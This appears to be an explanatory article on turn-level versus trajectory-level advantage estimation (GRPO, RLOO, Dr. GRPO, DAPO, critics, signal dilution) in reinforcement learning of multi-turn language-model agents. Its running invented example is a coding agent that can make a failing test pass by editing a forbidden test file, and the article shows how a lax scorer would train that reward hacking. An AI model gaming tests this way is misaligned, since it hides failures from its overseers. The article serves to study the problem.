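# Turn-level and trajectory-level advantage estimation in reinforcement learning of multi-turn language-model agents

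## What is an advantage, and at what level can it be assigned?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of worked examples. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less so. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning to train agents, models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results.

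An agent often receives a score only at the end of a run. For example, it may run a hundred commands on a software repository and then receive a 1 or 0, depending on whether the tests pass. *Credit assignment* is the problem of dividing that score among the commands. Training methods usually address it with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the model's average action at the same point. Some methods compute one advantage for the whole run, others one for each step or each token. This choice matters most when one step out of many determined the result.

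### The agent loop

An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run of an agent on a task and consists of *turns*. In each turn, the model writes a response, which may contain a tool call. The surrounding software executes any call and appends the result, called the *observation*, to the text the model reads next.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained question-answering models on this loop. The model writes until it completes either a search query or a final answer. After a query, the software fetches three passages from Wikipedia, adds them to the text and lets the model continue, for at most four rounds. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such a single score for the whole episode is called an *outcome reward*. Jin and colleagues deliberately gave no credit for good queries or tidy formatting.

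Many agents run for much longer than four rounds. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the typical range at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

### Return, value and advantage

Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, meaning everything the model has to go on, and let $a_t$ be the action it takes there. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes that action in that state. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

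$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks a reward for each step of delay. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people who train language models on human feedback normally set it to 1. If $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward is an outcome reward $R$, the return equals $R$ from every point in the episode, so we cannot tell a good step from a bad one by the return alone.

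Expectations can. Three definitions do most of the work from here on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The *value* $V$ of a state is the expected return if the agent follows its current policy from that state. The *action value* $Q$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy. The *advantage* is the difference, $A = Q - V$. Since $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might take, the advantages in any state average to zero under the policy. The advantage depends on the policy, so it changes as training changes the policy.

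Training aims to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u_t\,A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $u_t$ stands for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the gradient of the action's log-probability, which points in the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more probable. The advantage sets the sign and size of the step along this direction. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update.

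The derivation begins with a cruder formula that has $R$ in place of $A$. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its observations. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving $R$ times the sum of the policy's terms. Replacing $R$ at each step with its expectation given $s_t$ and $a_t$, which is $Q$, does not change the average. Subtracting $V$ from $Q$ then gives $A$.

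### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

Subtracting $V$ looks as if it ought to change the answer, because it turns some positive weights into negative ones. To see why it does not, suppose that every action in some state earned exactly the same score $b$. The policy would have no reason to prefer any of them, so the average update should be zero. It is zero: each action the model samples gets a push upward, but probability gained by one action has to come from the others, and over many samples the pushes cancel. Subtracting a baseline $b$ removes a uniform score of just this kind. In symbols,

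$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value, provided the baseline does not depend on the action being judged. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the baseline may depend on anything that happened earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking a baseline for a penalty or a bonus. A baseline is useful because without one, when rewards are 0 or 1, every success reinforces whatever the model did, and failures contribute nothing to the update.

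The cancellation also requires that the model sampled the actions from its own distribution. Observations don't meet this condition because a tool wrote them, so training code *masks* them by multiplying their part of the loss by zero. Without the mask, training would raise the probability that the model assigns to search results in successful episodes and lower it in failed ones. The model still reads the masked observations. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, keeps the returned rows visible in later turns but masks them in the loss, partly to keep the model from memorising the database's contents.

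Leaving out the mask can seriously hurt performance. Jin and colleagues trained the same models with and without it and averaged exact-match accuracy over seven question sets. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.303 with it and 0.262 without it. The smaller model did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven sets, though its scores there were very low either way. *Tool-Star* (2025) describes a worse failure in an agent with several tools, whose reward fell rapidly to −1 without the mask. The mistake is easy to make, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises engineers to build the mask segment by segment during the episode and to have the program stop if no model-written token reaches the loss.

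### One episode, three descriptions

The definitions above leave open what a "step" is. The same text supports at least three choices.

| Description | State | Action | Actions in an episode of 100 turns of 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | The task prompt | Everything the model writes in the episode | 1 |
| A sequence of turns | The prompt and all responses and observations so far | The model's next complete response | 100 |
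| A sequence of tokens | All text so far, including the unfinished response | The next token | 30,000 |

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for treating a whole response as one decision when training on human preferences. In that setting, the model writes a single response and a reward model scores it as a whole, so a partial response has no true reward of its own. In their experiments, REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. REINFORCE is one of the earliest policy-gradient methods, while PPO is more elaborate and treats each token as an action.

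Only part of Ahmadian and colleagues' argument carries over to agents. An agent's reward may also come only at the end, but their argument also relied on a setting with little randomness beyond the model's own sampling, and tools return outputs that the model does not control. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, give this lack of control as one reason why advantage estimates become noisier over many turns. They prefer to treat a whole response as the action because the environment reacts to whole responses. When each token is treated as an action, the state grows by one token at a time within a response and then by a whole block when an observation arrives.

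One difficulty specific to the turn-level description is deciding what the state should include. A repository contains files that the agent has not opened, and a website can change between two visits. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore models the agent's task as a *partially observable* decision process, in which the agent sees only some of the true state. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) notes that the standard workaround is to use the full interaction history as the state. An advantage is then an average over the hidden conditions consistent with that history.

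However, the history must be complete. Zhang's survey of credit assignment constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines the action and every recorded reward is 1. Two worlds in which the action has opposite effects would produce identical logs, so no estimator could recover even the sign of the credit. This problem arises because the action depends on something missing from the log. Recording everything the model read and sampling actions at random from the policy avoids it.

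With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end of the trajectory, the advantages of the tokens in a response sum exactly to the advantage of the turn. The only randomness within a response is the model's own sampling, so a token's advantage is the value just after it minus the value just before it. When these differences are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value after the last token minus the value before the first, which is the turn's advantage. The observation that follows also changes the value, but that change averages to zero and no action gets credit for it.

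Choosing a description of the episode does not settle how finely to assign credit. A *trajectory-level* estimator computes one number $\hat{A}$ per episode and applies it throughout, while a *turn-level* estimator computes a separate $\hat{A}_t$ for each turn:

$$\hat{g}_{\text{traj}} = \hat{A} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \qquad\qquad \hat{g}_{\text{turn}} = \sum_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

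A *token-level* estimator has the same form as a turn-level estimator but treats each token as a step. Methods often mix levels. For example, GRPO, the most widely used trajectory-level method, sums its loss over tokens but gives every token in an episode the same advantage.

### A decision at turn 80

In an invented example, a coding agent works for 100 turns and writes 300 tokens in each. At turn 80 it finds that it cannot make one of the tests pass without breaking its instructions. It can either report this or make the test pass by editing the test file, which its instructions forbid. Its current policy reports with probability 0.7 and edits with probability 0.3. The final reward is 1 with probability 0.8 after a report and 0.2 after an edit, and is otherwise 0. The other 99 turns do not affect the reward.

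The value just before the choice is

$$V = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62,$$

and the advantages are

$$A(\text{report}) = 0.8 - 0.62 = +0.18, \qquad A(\text{edit}) = 0.2 - 0.62 = -0.42.$$

The two advantages, +0.18 and −0.42, sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. The value is 0.62 from the first turn up to the choice, then 0.8 or 0.2 until the end, so every other turn has an advantage of zero. If a single token in turn 80 commits the agent to one option, such as the name of the command it calls, that token has the full advantage of +0.18 or −0.42. If the reasoning before the command first raises the probability of a report from 0.7 to 0.9, the value rises to 0.74. The reasoning then has an advantage of +0.12, and the tokens that complete the report account for the remaining +0.06.

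In the example, subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its expected value. Suppose the only parameter is the log-odds of reporting, so that $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.3 for a report and −0.7 for an edit. The expected gradient from turn 80 is 0.126 whether the weight is the raw reward, the reward minus 0.62, or the true advantage. The variance is about 0.064 with the raw reward, 0.046 with the reward minus 0.62, and 0.012 with the true advantage. The last two differ because subtracting a correct baseline does not remove the randomness in the final score. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the value the variance-minimizing baseline. That is slightly too strong, because a baseline of 0.38 would reduce the variance here to 0.034. Schulman and colleagues claim only that the advantage gives almost the lowest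 variance possible.

The invented agent, with one decisive turn in a hundred, is an extreme case, because real turns are rarely as completely inconsequential as its other 99. Pernot and Retault describe coding agents in similar terms, with a handful of commitments, such as which file to patch, among many interchangeable steps. *CARL* (2025) measured a less extreme pattern in a search agent on 70 questions. Resampling the action made almost no difference to the outcome in over half of the 294 states, while about a tenth of the states had a large spread in reward. Those episodes had only around four states each, so they are weak evidence about runs of 100 turns.

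Advantages also change as the policy changes. Once the agent reports 99% of the time, the value is 0.794, and the advantages become +0.006 for reporting and −0.594 for editing. Almost all of the remaining learning signal then comes from the rare episodes where the agent still edits the file.

These definitions do not favour honesty. Suppose the scorer checked little beyond whether the tests pass, and the two reward probabilities were swapped, to 0.2 after a report and 0.8 after an edit. The value before the choice would be 0.38, and the advantages would be −0.18 for reporting and +0.42 for editing. An exact turn-level estimator would then assign credit to the right turn, and training on its estimates would teach the agent to edit the protected file.

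## How does GRPO turn one final reward into an advantage for every token?

The advantages in the turn-80 example, +0.18 for a report and −0.42 for an edit, depend on success probabilities that are unknown during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids estimating these probabilities by running the agent several times on the same task, comparing the final rewards, and giving every token in an episode the same advantage.

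*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems. PPO, the usual method at the time, needs a *critic*, a learned model that predicts value. GRPO drops the critic partly because a critic is typically about as large as the policy and so takes a lot of memory and computation. A critic is also hard to train, because it must predict a value at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

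### The calculation, step by step

For each task, GRPO works as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ episodes from the current policy.
2. Score each episode, which gives rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

4. Copy $\hat{A}_i$ to every token that the model wrote in episode $i$.
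5. Update the policy, with a limit on how far each token's probability can move.

Suppose five of eight episodes succeed with reward 1 and three fail with reward 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5 \times 3}/8 \approx 0.484$. Each success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.625)/0.484 \approx +0.77$, and each failure gets $(0 - 0.625)/0.484 \approx -1.29$. The eight advantages sum to zero. If each episode has 100 turns of 300 tokens, all 30,000 tokens in a successful episode get +0.77, regardless of what each contributed to the success.

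The last step maximizes the *clipped objective* that GRPO takes over from PPO. Let $L_i$ be the number of tokens the model wrote in episode $i$, and let $w_{i,k}$ be the probability of token $k$ under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{k=1}^{L_i}\min\Big(w_{i,k}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,k},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big).$$

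GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it reaches $1+\varepsilon$ times its value at sampling if the advantage is positive, and stops lowering it at $1-\varepsilon$ times that value if the advantage is negative. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model, though many later versions omit this.

Clipping can treat two tokens of an episode differently, but the difference depends on how far their probabilities have moved, not on how much they contributed to the reward. It also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every probability ratio is 1. DeepSeek made only this first update in each round of sampling, with 64 answers per question. Its 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

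### What happens at turn 80

The invented agent reports the problem in 70% of episodes and succeeds in 80% of those. The other 20% fail despite the honest report, so GRPO penalizes an honest report in $0.7 \times 0.2 = 14\%$ of all episodes. The agent makes the forbidden edit in the remaining 30% of episodes and succeeds in 20% of those, so GRPO rewards a forbidden edit in $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$ of all episodes. In total, 20% of episodes push the decision at turn 80 the wrong way.

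Even so, GRPO learns the right lesson on average. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why with an identity for rewards of 0 or 1. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of an episode's log-probability among the successes, and $\bar{s}_-$ the same average among the failures. Before clipping and any division by length, the update for one task is exactly

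$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In other words, GRPO makes the model more like its successful episodes and less like its failed ones. An honest report appears in about 90% of this agent's successes but only 37% of its failures, so the update favours reporting. The other 99 turns look the same on average in successes and failures, and their average push is zero. GRPO never identifies turn 80 as the turn that mattered. It relies on the other differences between episodes averaging out over many groups.

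In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is +0.37 for episodes with a report and −0.87 for episodes with an edit. These are the true advantages divided by the standard deviation, 0.485.

GRPO mislabels many steps in real episodes. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent early in its training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with eight runs per task and at most 50 steps per run. It classed about 22% of the steps in failed episodes as progress, which GRPO would penalize, and about 65% of the steps in successful episodes as no progress, which GRPO would reinforce. These shares depend on the definition of progress and describe an agent that was still poor at the task.

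### Other baselines and other normalizations

GRPO's group mean includes the reward of the episode it judges. Strictly, this violates the condition that a baseline must not depend on the action. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, avoids this by comparing each episode with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

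In the group of eight, a success has a baseline of 4/7 and gets +0.43, while a failure has a baseline of 5/7 and gets −0.71. The correction is small. Subtracting the full group mean gives +0.375 and −0.625, which are the RLOO values multiplied by 7/8. Because this factor is the same for every episode, a slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much different tasks count. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias towards questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the division. If only one episode in eight succeeds, GRPO gives that episode an advantage of +2.65, while Dr. GRPO gives it +0.875. If that success came from editing the test file, GRPO reinforces the edit more than three times as strongly as it reinforces a success in the group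 with five successes.

Dr. GRPO still learns less from unevenly split groups than from evenly split ones. *DisCO* (2025) treats this as a remaining difficulty bias, since a question with success probability $p$ has weight $p(1-p)$. Bay and Yearick instead describe Dr. GRPO as optimizing raw accuracy without extra weighting. The mathematics is the same in both accounts. If the goal is the average success rate, the factor $p(1-p)$ is part of the gradient, and removing it would change the objective.

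Dr. GRPO also divides by a constant instead of each episode's length. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table applies all four methods to the group with five successes.

| Method | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | How the method weights tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.77 | −1.29 | Averages within each episode, then across episodes |
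| RLOO | +0.43 | −0.71 | Sums over the whole episode, treated as one action |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.375 | −0.625 | Divides by a fixed constant |
| DAPO | +0.77 | −1.29 | Averages over all tokens in the group |

None of the four distinguishes between turns. DAPO's "token-level loss" averages over tokens, but every token in an episode still has the same advantage. Developers also combine parts of different methods. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a mathematics agent that uses tools, keeps GRPO's average within each episode but adopts two of DAPO's changes, a higher upper clipping limit and no penalty for drift.

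*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. This version needs a reward for each step, which an agent with only a final score does not have.

### What length normalization changes

If an episode's 30,000 tokens are split equally among 100 turns, turn 80 has 300 of them. GRPO averages the loss over the episode's tokens, so turn 80 gets 1% of the weight. This small weight is not why a decisive turn is hard to learn from.

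Dividing by 30,000 shrinks the useful push from turn 80 and the random pushes from the other 99 turns by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If all episodes are equally long, a larger learning rate undoes the division completely, and optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient, largely undo it automatically. Rescaling can't fix a loss of signal-to-noise ratio, because that loss comes from the random pushes themselves.

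Length normalization distorts learning when episodes differ in length. Suppose the agent edits the test file in two episodes of a group and both fail, one after 30,000 tokens and the other after 60,000. Under GRPO, the edit's tokens in the longer episode each receive half the penalty of those in the shorter one, although the agent made the same choice. Among successful episodes, shorter ones receive more reinforcement per token. Dr. GRPO and DAPO both remove this difference within a group.

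Experiments on single responses show this effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO reduced this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets substantially shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also finds a length bias and traces much of it to training on incorrect responses. Switching to PPO does not necessarily avoid the problem. PPO's standard objective does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined did.

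### When every reward in the group is the same

If all eight episodes succeed or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing about the task from such a group, however much the episodes differ. If some agents reported honestly, others edited the tests, and all of them received a reward of 1, GRPO would not reinforce either behavior more than the other.

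If the success probability is $p$, a group of $G$ has identical rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For the turn-80 agent and groups of eight, this is only about 2%, but it rises to 16% once the agent reports 99% of the time. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards, based on 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. Larger groups help, but they require more sampling. Bay and Yearick calculated that a problem the model solves half the time needs 11 samples to reach 95% of the average update of a very large group, while one it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

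Even with mixed rewards, a group provides little signal about the decision at turn 80 unless it contains both a report and an edit. Once the agent reports 99% of the time, 92% of groups consist of eight reports. If their rewards are mixed, some reports get positive advantages and others negative ones, but the advantages sum to zero, so their effects on the probability of reporting roughly cancel.

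DAPO handles groups with identical rewards by *dynamic sampling*, which discards them and samples more tasks until the batch is full. In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO scored 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the full method scored 50%. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised the score from 42% to 50%, while the token-level loss had added one point. The team added its changes one after another, so the gains may depend on the order. Each task also required only a single response. For an agent, discarding a group of eight means discarding eight complete runs.

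GRPO can also magnify small secondary rewards. Suppose all eight episodes succeed, but four earn an extra 0.01 for brevity. The standard deviation is then 0.005, so those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. *EFRame* (2025) warns that this can reward wrong answers for being short or penalize correct ones for being long, and recommends 0-or-1 rewards where possible.

### Collapse in multi-turn training

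*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested GRPO and PPO on small agents. A 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on three simple games: Bandit, a single choice between two uncertain payoffs; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; and Frozen Lake, a grid where moves have partly random results. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each batch had 16 episodes from each of 8 starting states, and an episode lasted at most five turns.

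On Bandit and Sokoban, PPO and GRPO both improved at first and then collapsed, but PPO lasted longer and reached higher scores. GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, perhaps because the randomness there makes values hard for PPO's critic to predict. Both methods did well on WebShop. Li and colleagues, who proposed Turn-PPO, also report GRPO runs that crashed.

Before the collapse, the Bandit agents had reasoned in varied ways about their options. Afterwards they repeated the same phrases, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap". The spread of rewards often fell before performance did. In the PPO run on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward collapsed around step 90. Runs rarely recovered after the size of the gradient spiked.

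As a remedy, Wang and colleagues trained only on the starting states whose rewards varied most. This resembles dynamic sampling but is stricter. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the starting states extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The filtering helped GRPO only modestly.

The model's reasoning also became shorter, falling on Sokoban from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that a sparse final reward does not distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. This is plausible, but *RAGEN* does not show that sharing one advantage across turns causes the collapse. Training also collapsed and reasoning shortened on Bandit, which has only one turn and therefore no credit to divide between turns. PPO, which computes a separate advantage for each token, collapsed too.

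### The case for GRPO

GRPO's main attraction is that it has no critic whose errors could distort training. If a critic overestimated the value of the state after an edit, training would make the agent more likely to edit, even if the final rewards did not support this. GRPO uses only rewards that the agent received. It also needs less memory. PPO can require up to four models in memory at once, by Ahmadian and colleagues' count: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and a reward model. GRPO removes the critic, and a program that checks the result can replace the reward model.

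The learning signal is also unbiased, up to a constant factor, if we only subtract the group mean. The expected gradient is 7/8 of the true one at turn 80 and zero at each routine turn. For a single task with 0-or-1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the direction of the expected update, only how much weight the task gets relative to others.

GRPO can work on long tasks too. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBSD*, used it as a baseline to train a 30-billion-parameter search agent on 575 questions. It raised the agent's score from 31.75 to 38.25 on their validation questions, and from 29.83 to 32.33 on 300 questions from BrowseComp, a difficult web-browsing test. Their own turn-level method did better on both, but the agent still improved with GRPO's shared advantage. The drawback of sharing the advantage is that training needs many episodes for the random increases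 and decreases in the probability of routine turns to average out.

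## Why does one decisive turn get diluted in a long episode?

The more noise inconsequential turns add, the more episodes GRPO needs before its random updates to those turns average out. Pernot and Retault work out this relationship mathematically and call the effect *signal dilution*.

### Critical and routine turns

Pernot and Retault call a state *routine* if the final reward has the same probability distribution whichever action the agent takes there, considering only actions that its current policy might take. Any other state is *critical*. A turn is critical or routine according to the state in which the agent takes it. *Decision density* is the expected number of critical turns $\bar{C}$ divided by the number of turns $T$:

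$$\rho = \bar{C}/T.$$

The turn-80 agent has a density of 1/100.

Spielberg and Azaria (2022) introduced an earlier form of this idea for games in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*. They defined a state's criticality as how much the choice of action there affects the expected return. Pernot and Retault compare whole reward distributions, not just averages, because GRPO's advantage is a nonlinear function of the rewards, so two actions with the same average reward could still get different average advantages. When rewards are only 0 or 1, comparing averages is enough because the average determines the distribution.

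Both the policy and the reward affect which turns are critical. Turn 80 would be routine if the agent had no chance of editing the test file, or if the scorer rewarded reports and edits equally often. In the second case, no estimator could learn anything from the turn.

### Cancelling turn by turn or only on average

As before, $u_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action at turn $t$, also called its *score*. We can split the trajectory-level gradient of one episode into two sums:

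$$\hat{g}_{\text{traj}} = \hat{A}\sum_{t\ \text{critical}} u_t \;+\; \hat{A}\sum_{t\ \text{routine}} u_t.$$

The routine sum averages to zero. At a routine state, the action carries no information about the final reward, so the average of $\hat{A}$ is the same number $c$ whichever action the agent takes. The turn's average contribution is therefore $c\,\mathbb{E}[u_t] = 0$, by the same cancellation that keeps a baseline from biasing the gradient. The proof requires only that $\hat{A}$ depend solely on the group's final rewards, so it applies to GRPO even though GRPO's group mean includes the reward of the episode being scored.

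With a perfect critic, a turn-level estimator gives routine turns an advantage of exactly zero in every episode, not just on average, because all actions at a routine state have the same expected return. Routine turns therefore contribute nothing to the update.

The difference shows up in individual episodes. Suppose that at turn 12 the agent can list the files in a directory with either of two equivalent commands. GRPO makes the chosen command more probable if the episode succeeds and less probable if it fails, although the command had nothing to do with the result. If $N$ routine turns have independent scores with variance $v$ each, their combined contribution to one parameter has variance

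$$\text{Var}\Big(\hat{A}\sum_{t\ \text{routine}} u_t\Big) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}^2]\,N\,v.$$

The average push from these turns stays at zero, while the variance grows in proportion to their number.

### The square-root law

Pernot and Retault measure the cost with the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the size of the expected gradient divided by the standard deviation of the sampled gradient. They keep the number of critical turns fixed and add routine turns. The expected gradient then stays about the same size for both estimators, and so does the variance of the turn-level estimator. The variance of the trajectory-level estimator grows in proportion to $T$. Up to constant factors, therefore,

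$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{traj}}} \;\propto\; \sqrt{T} = \sqrt{\bar{C}/\rho} \;\propto\; \rho^{-1/2}.$$

If the density falls to a quarter, the gap between the estimators doubles.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The critic is perfect.
- Adding routine turns leaves the signal and the noise from the critical turns within fixed bounds.
- The number of routine turns grows in proportion to the length of the episode.
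- Trajectory-level advantages do not vanish in episodes with many routine turns. They do vanish when every episode in a group has the same reward.
- The agent's choices at routine turns stay random, so that each adds some variance. This fails when the policy becomes almost deterministic there, as often happens late in training.
- The scores of routine turns do not line up with one another over long stretches, which would make the variance grow faster than $T$.

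The analysis also leaves out clipping and the penalty for drift. (Dividing by episode length would scale signal and noise alike if all episodes were equally long.)

If the advantages vanish or the routine choices lose their randomness, the gap grows more slowly than $\rho^{-1/2}$. Pernot and Retault therefore describe the law as an upper envelope for real agents. It limits how fast the gap grows as decisions become rarer, but the gap itself can exceed $\rho^{-1/2}$ because the constant factor can be greater than 1.

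A learned critic makes errors, and each error gives a routine turn a nonzero advantage. Let $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ be the variance that these errors add to the gradient per turn. The law then becomes

$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{traj}}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma_\epsilon^2}}.$$

The square-root law holds while $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is far below $\rho$. Once $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is far above $\rho$, the gap levels off at a value set by $1/\sigma_\epsilon$, however rare the decisions become. A critic is therefore most useful when decisions are rare, but it also has to be most accurate then. The formula assumes that the critic's errors average to zero. If the critic consistently overrates the state after a forbidden edit, for example, averaging over more episodes does not remove that error.

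### Turn 80 among 99 other choices

Suppose each of the invented coding agent's 100 turns is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of all these choices. Every turn then has the same two possible scores as turn 80, 0.3 and −0.7, with variance $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. As before, only turn 80 affects the reward, and the baseline is 0.62.

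The expected gradient is still 0.126 for both estimators, but the variances are now very different. The reward has variance $0.62 \times 0.38 = 0.2356$, so at trajectory level the 99 routine turns contribute

$$0.2356 \times 99 \times 0.21 \approx 4.90.$$

Turn 80 adds 0.046, for a total of about 4.94. With a perfect critic only turn 80 contributes, and the variance stays at 0.012.

Averaging $n$ episodes divides the variance by $n$, so the number needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 is the variance divided by the squared expected gradient. At trajectory level this is $4.94 / 0.126^2 \approx 311$ episodes, or about 39 groups of eight, compared with about one episode with a perfect critic. Even at a ratio of 1, an update moves the parameter the wrong way about one time in six if the noise is roughly normal.

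| | Trajectory level, turn 80 alone | Trajectory level, 100 turns | Perfect critic, either length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradient | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| Variance | 0.046 | 4.94 | 0.012 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of one episode | 0.59 | 0.057 | 1.15 |
| Episodes for a ratio of 1 | 2.9 | 311 | 0.8 |

Lengthening the episode to 100 turns leaves the expected gradient at 0.126 but raises the variance about a hundredfold (108 times here). The number of episodes needed for a given precision grows by the same factor, while the signal-to-noise ratio falls by its square root, about 10. At 100 turns, the variances of the two estimators differ by a factor of about 409, and their signal-to-noise ratios by a factor of about 20. That is twice the $\rho^{-1/2}$ of 10, because the perfect critic's ratio is 1.9 times as high even with no routine turns. The perfect critic removes the luck in the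 final score as well as the noise from other turns.

Critic errors quickly reduce the benefit of turn-level estimation. If the critic's estimate of each turn's advantage has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance rises from 0.012 to about 0.22, and reaching a ratio of 1 takes 14 episodes instead of one. If the error's standard deviation reaches about 0.485, the same as that of the final reward, the turn-level estimator is no better than the trajectory-level one.

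The example is heavily idealized, especially in assuming that all turns share a single parameter. If turn 80 had its own parameter, the other 99 turns could not affect it. GRPO would then need about three episodes to reach a ratio of 1 on that parameter, regardless of episode length, and the noise would appear as random drift in the routine choices. A language model falls between these two cases. It uses the same weights for every turn, but the updates for choosing a file-listing command and for deciding whether to report a problem push those weights in partly different directions.

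It is also unrealistic to assume that every routine choice is as random as the decisive one. If the two actions at each routine turn have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the score variance of each of these turns falls from 0.21 to 0.0099. The trajectory-level estimator then needs only about 17 episodes, and the gap in signal-to-noise ratio shrinks from 20 to 4.8. *CARL* found that its search agent's choice of action was more random, as measured by entropy, at states where the choice mattered a lot than at states where it mattered little.

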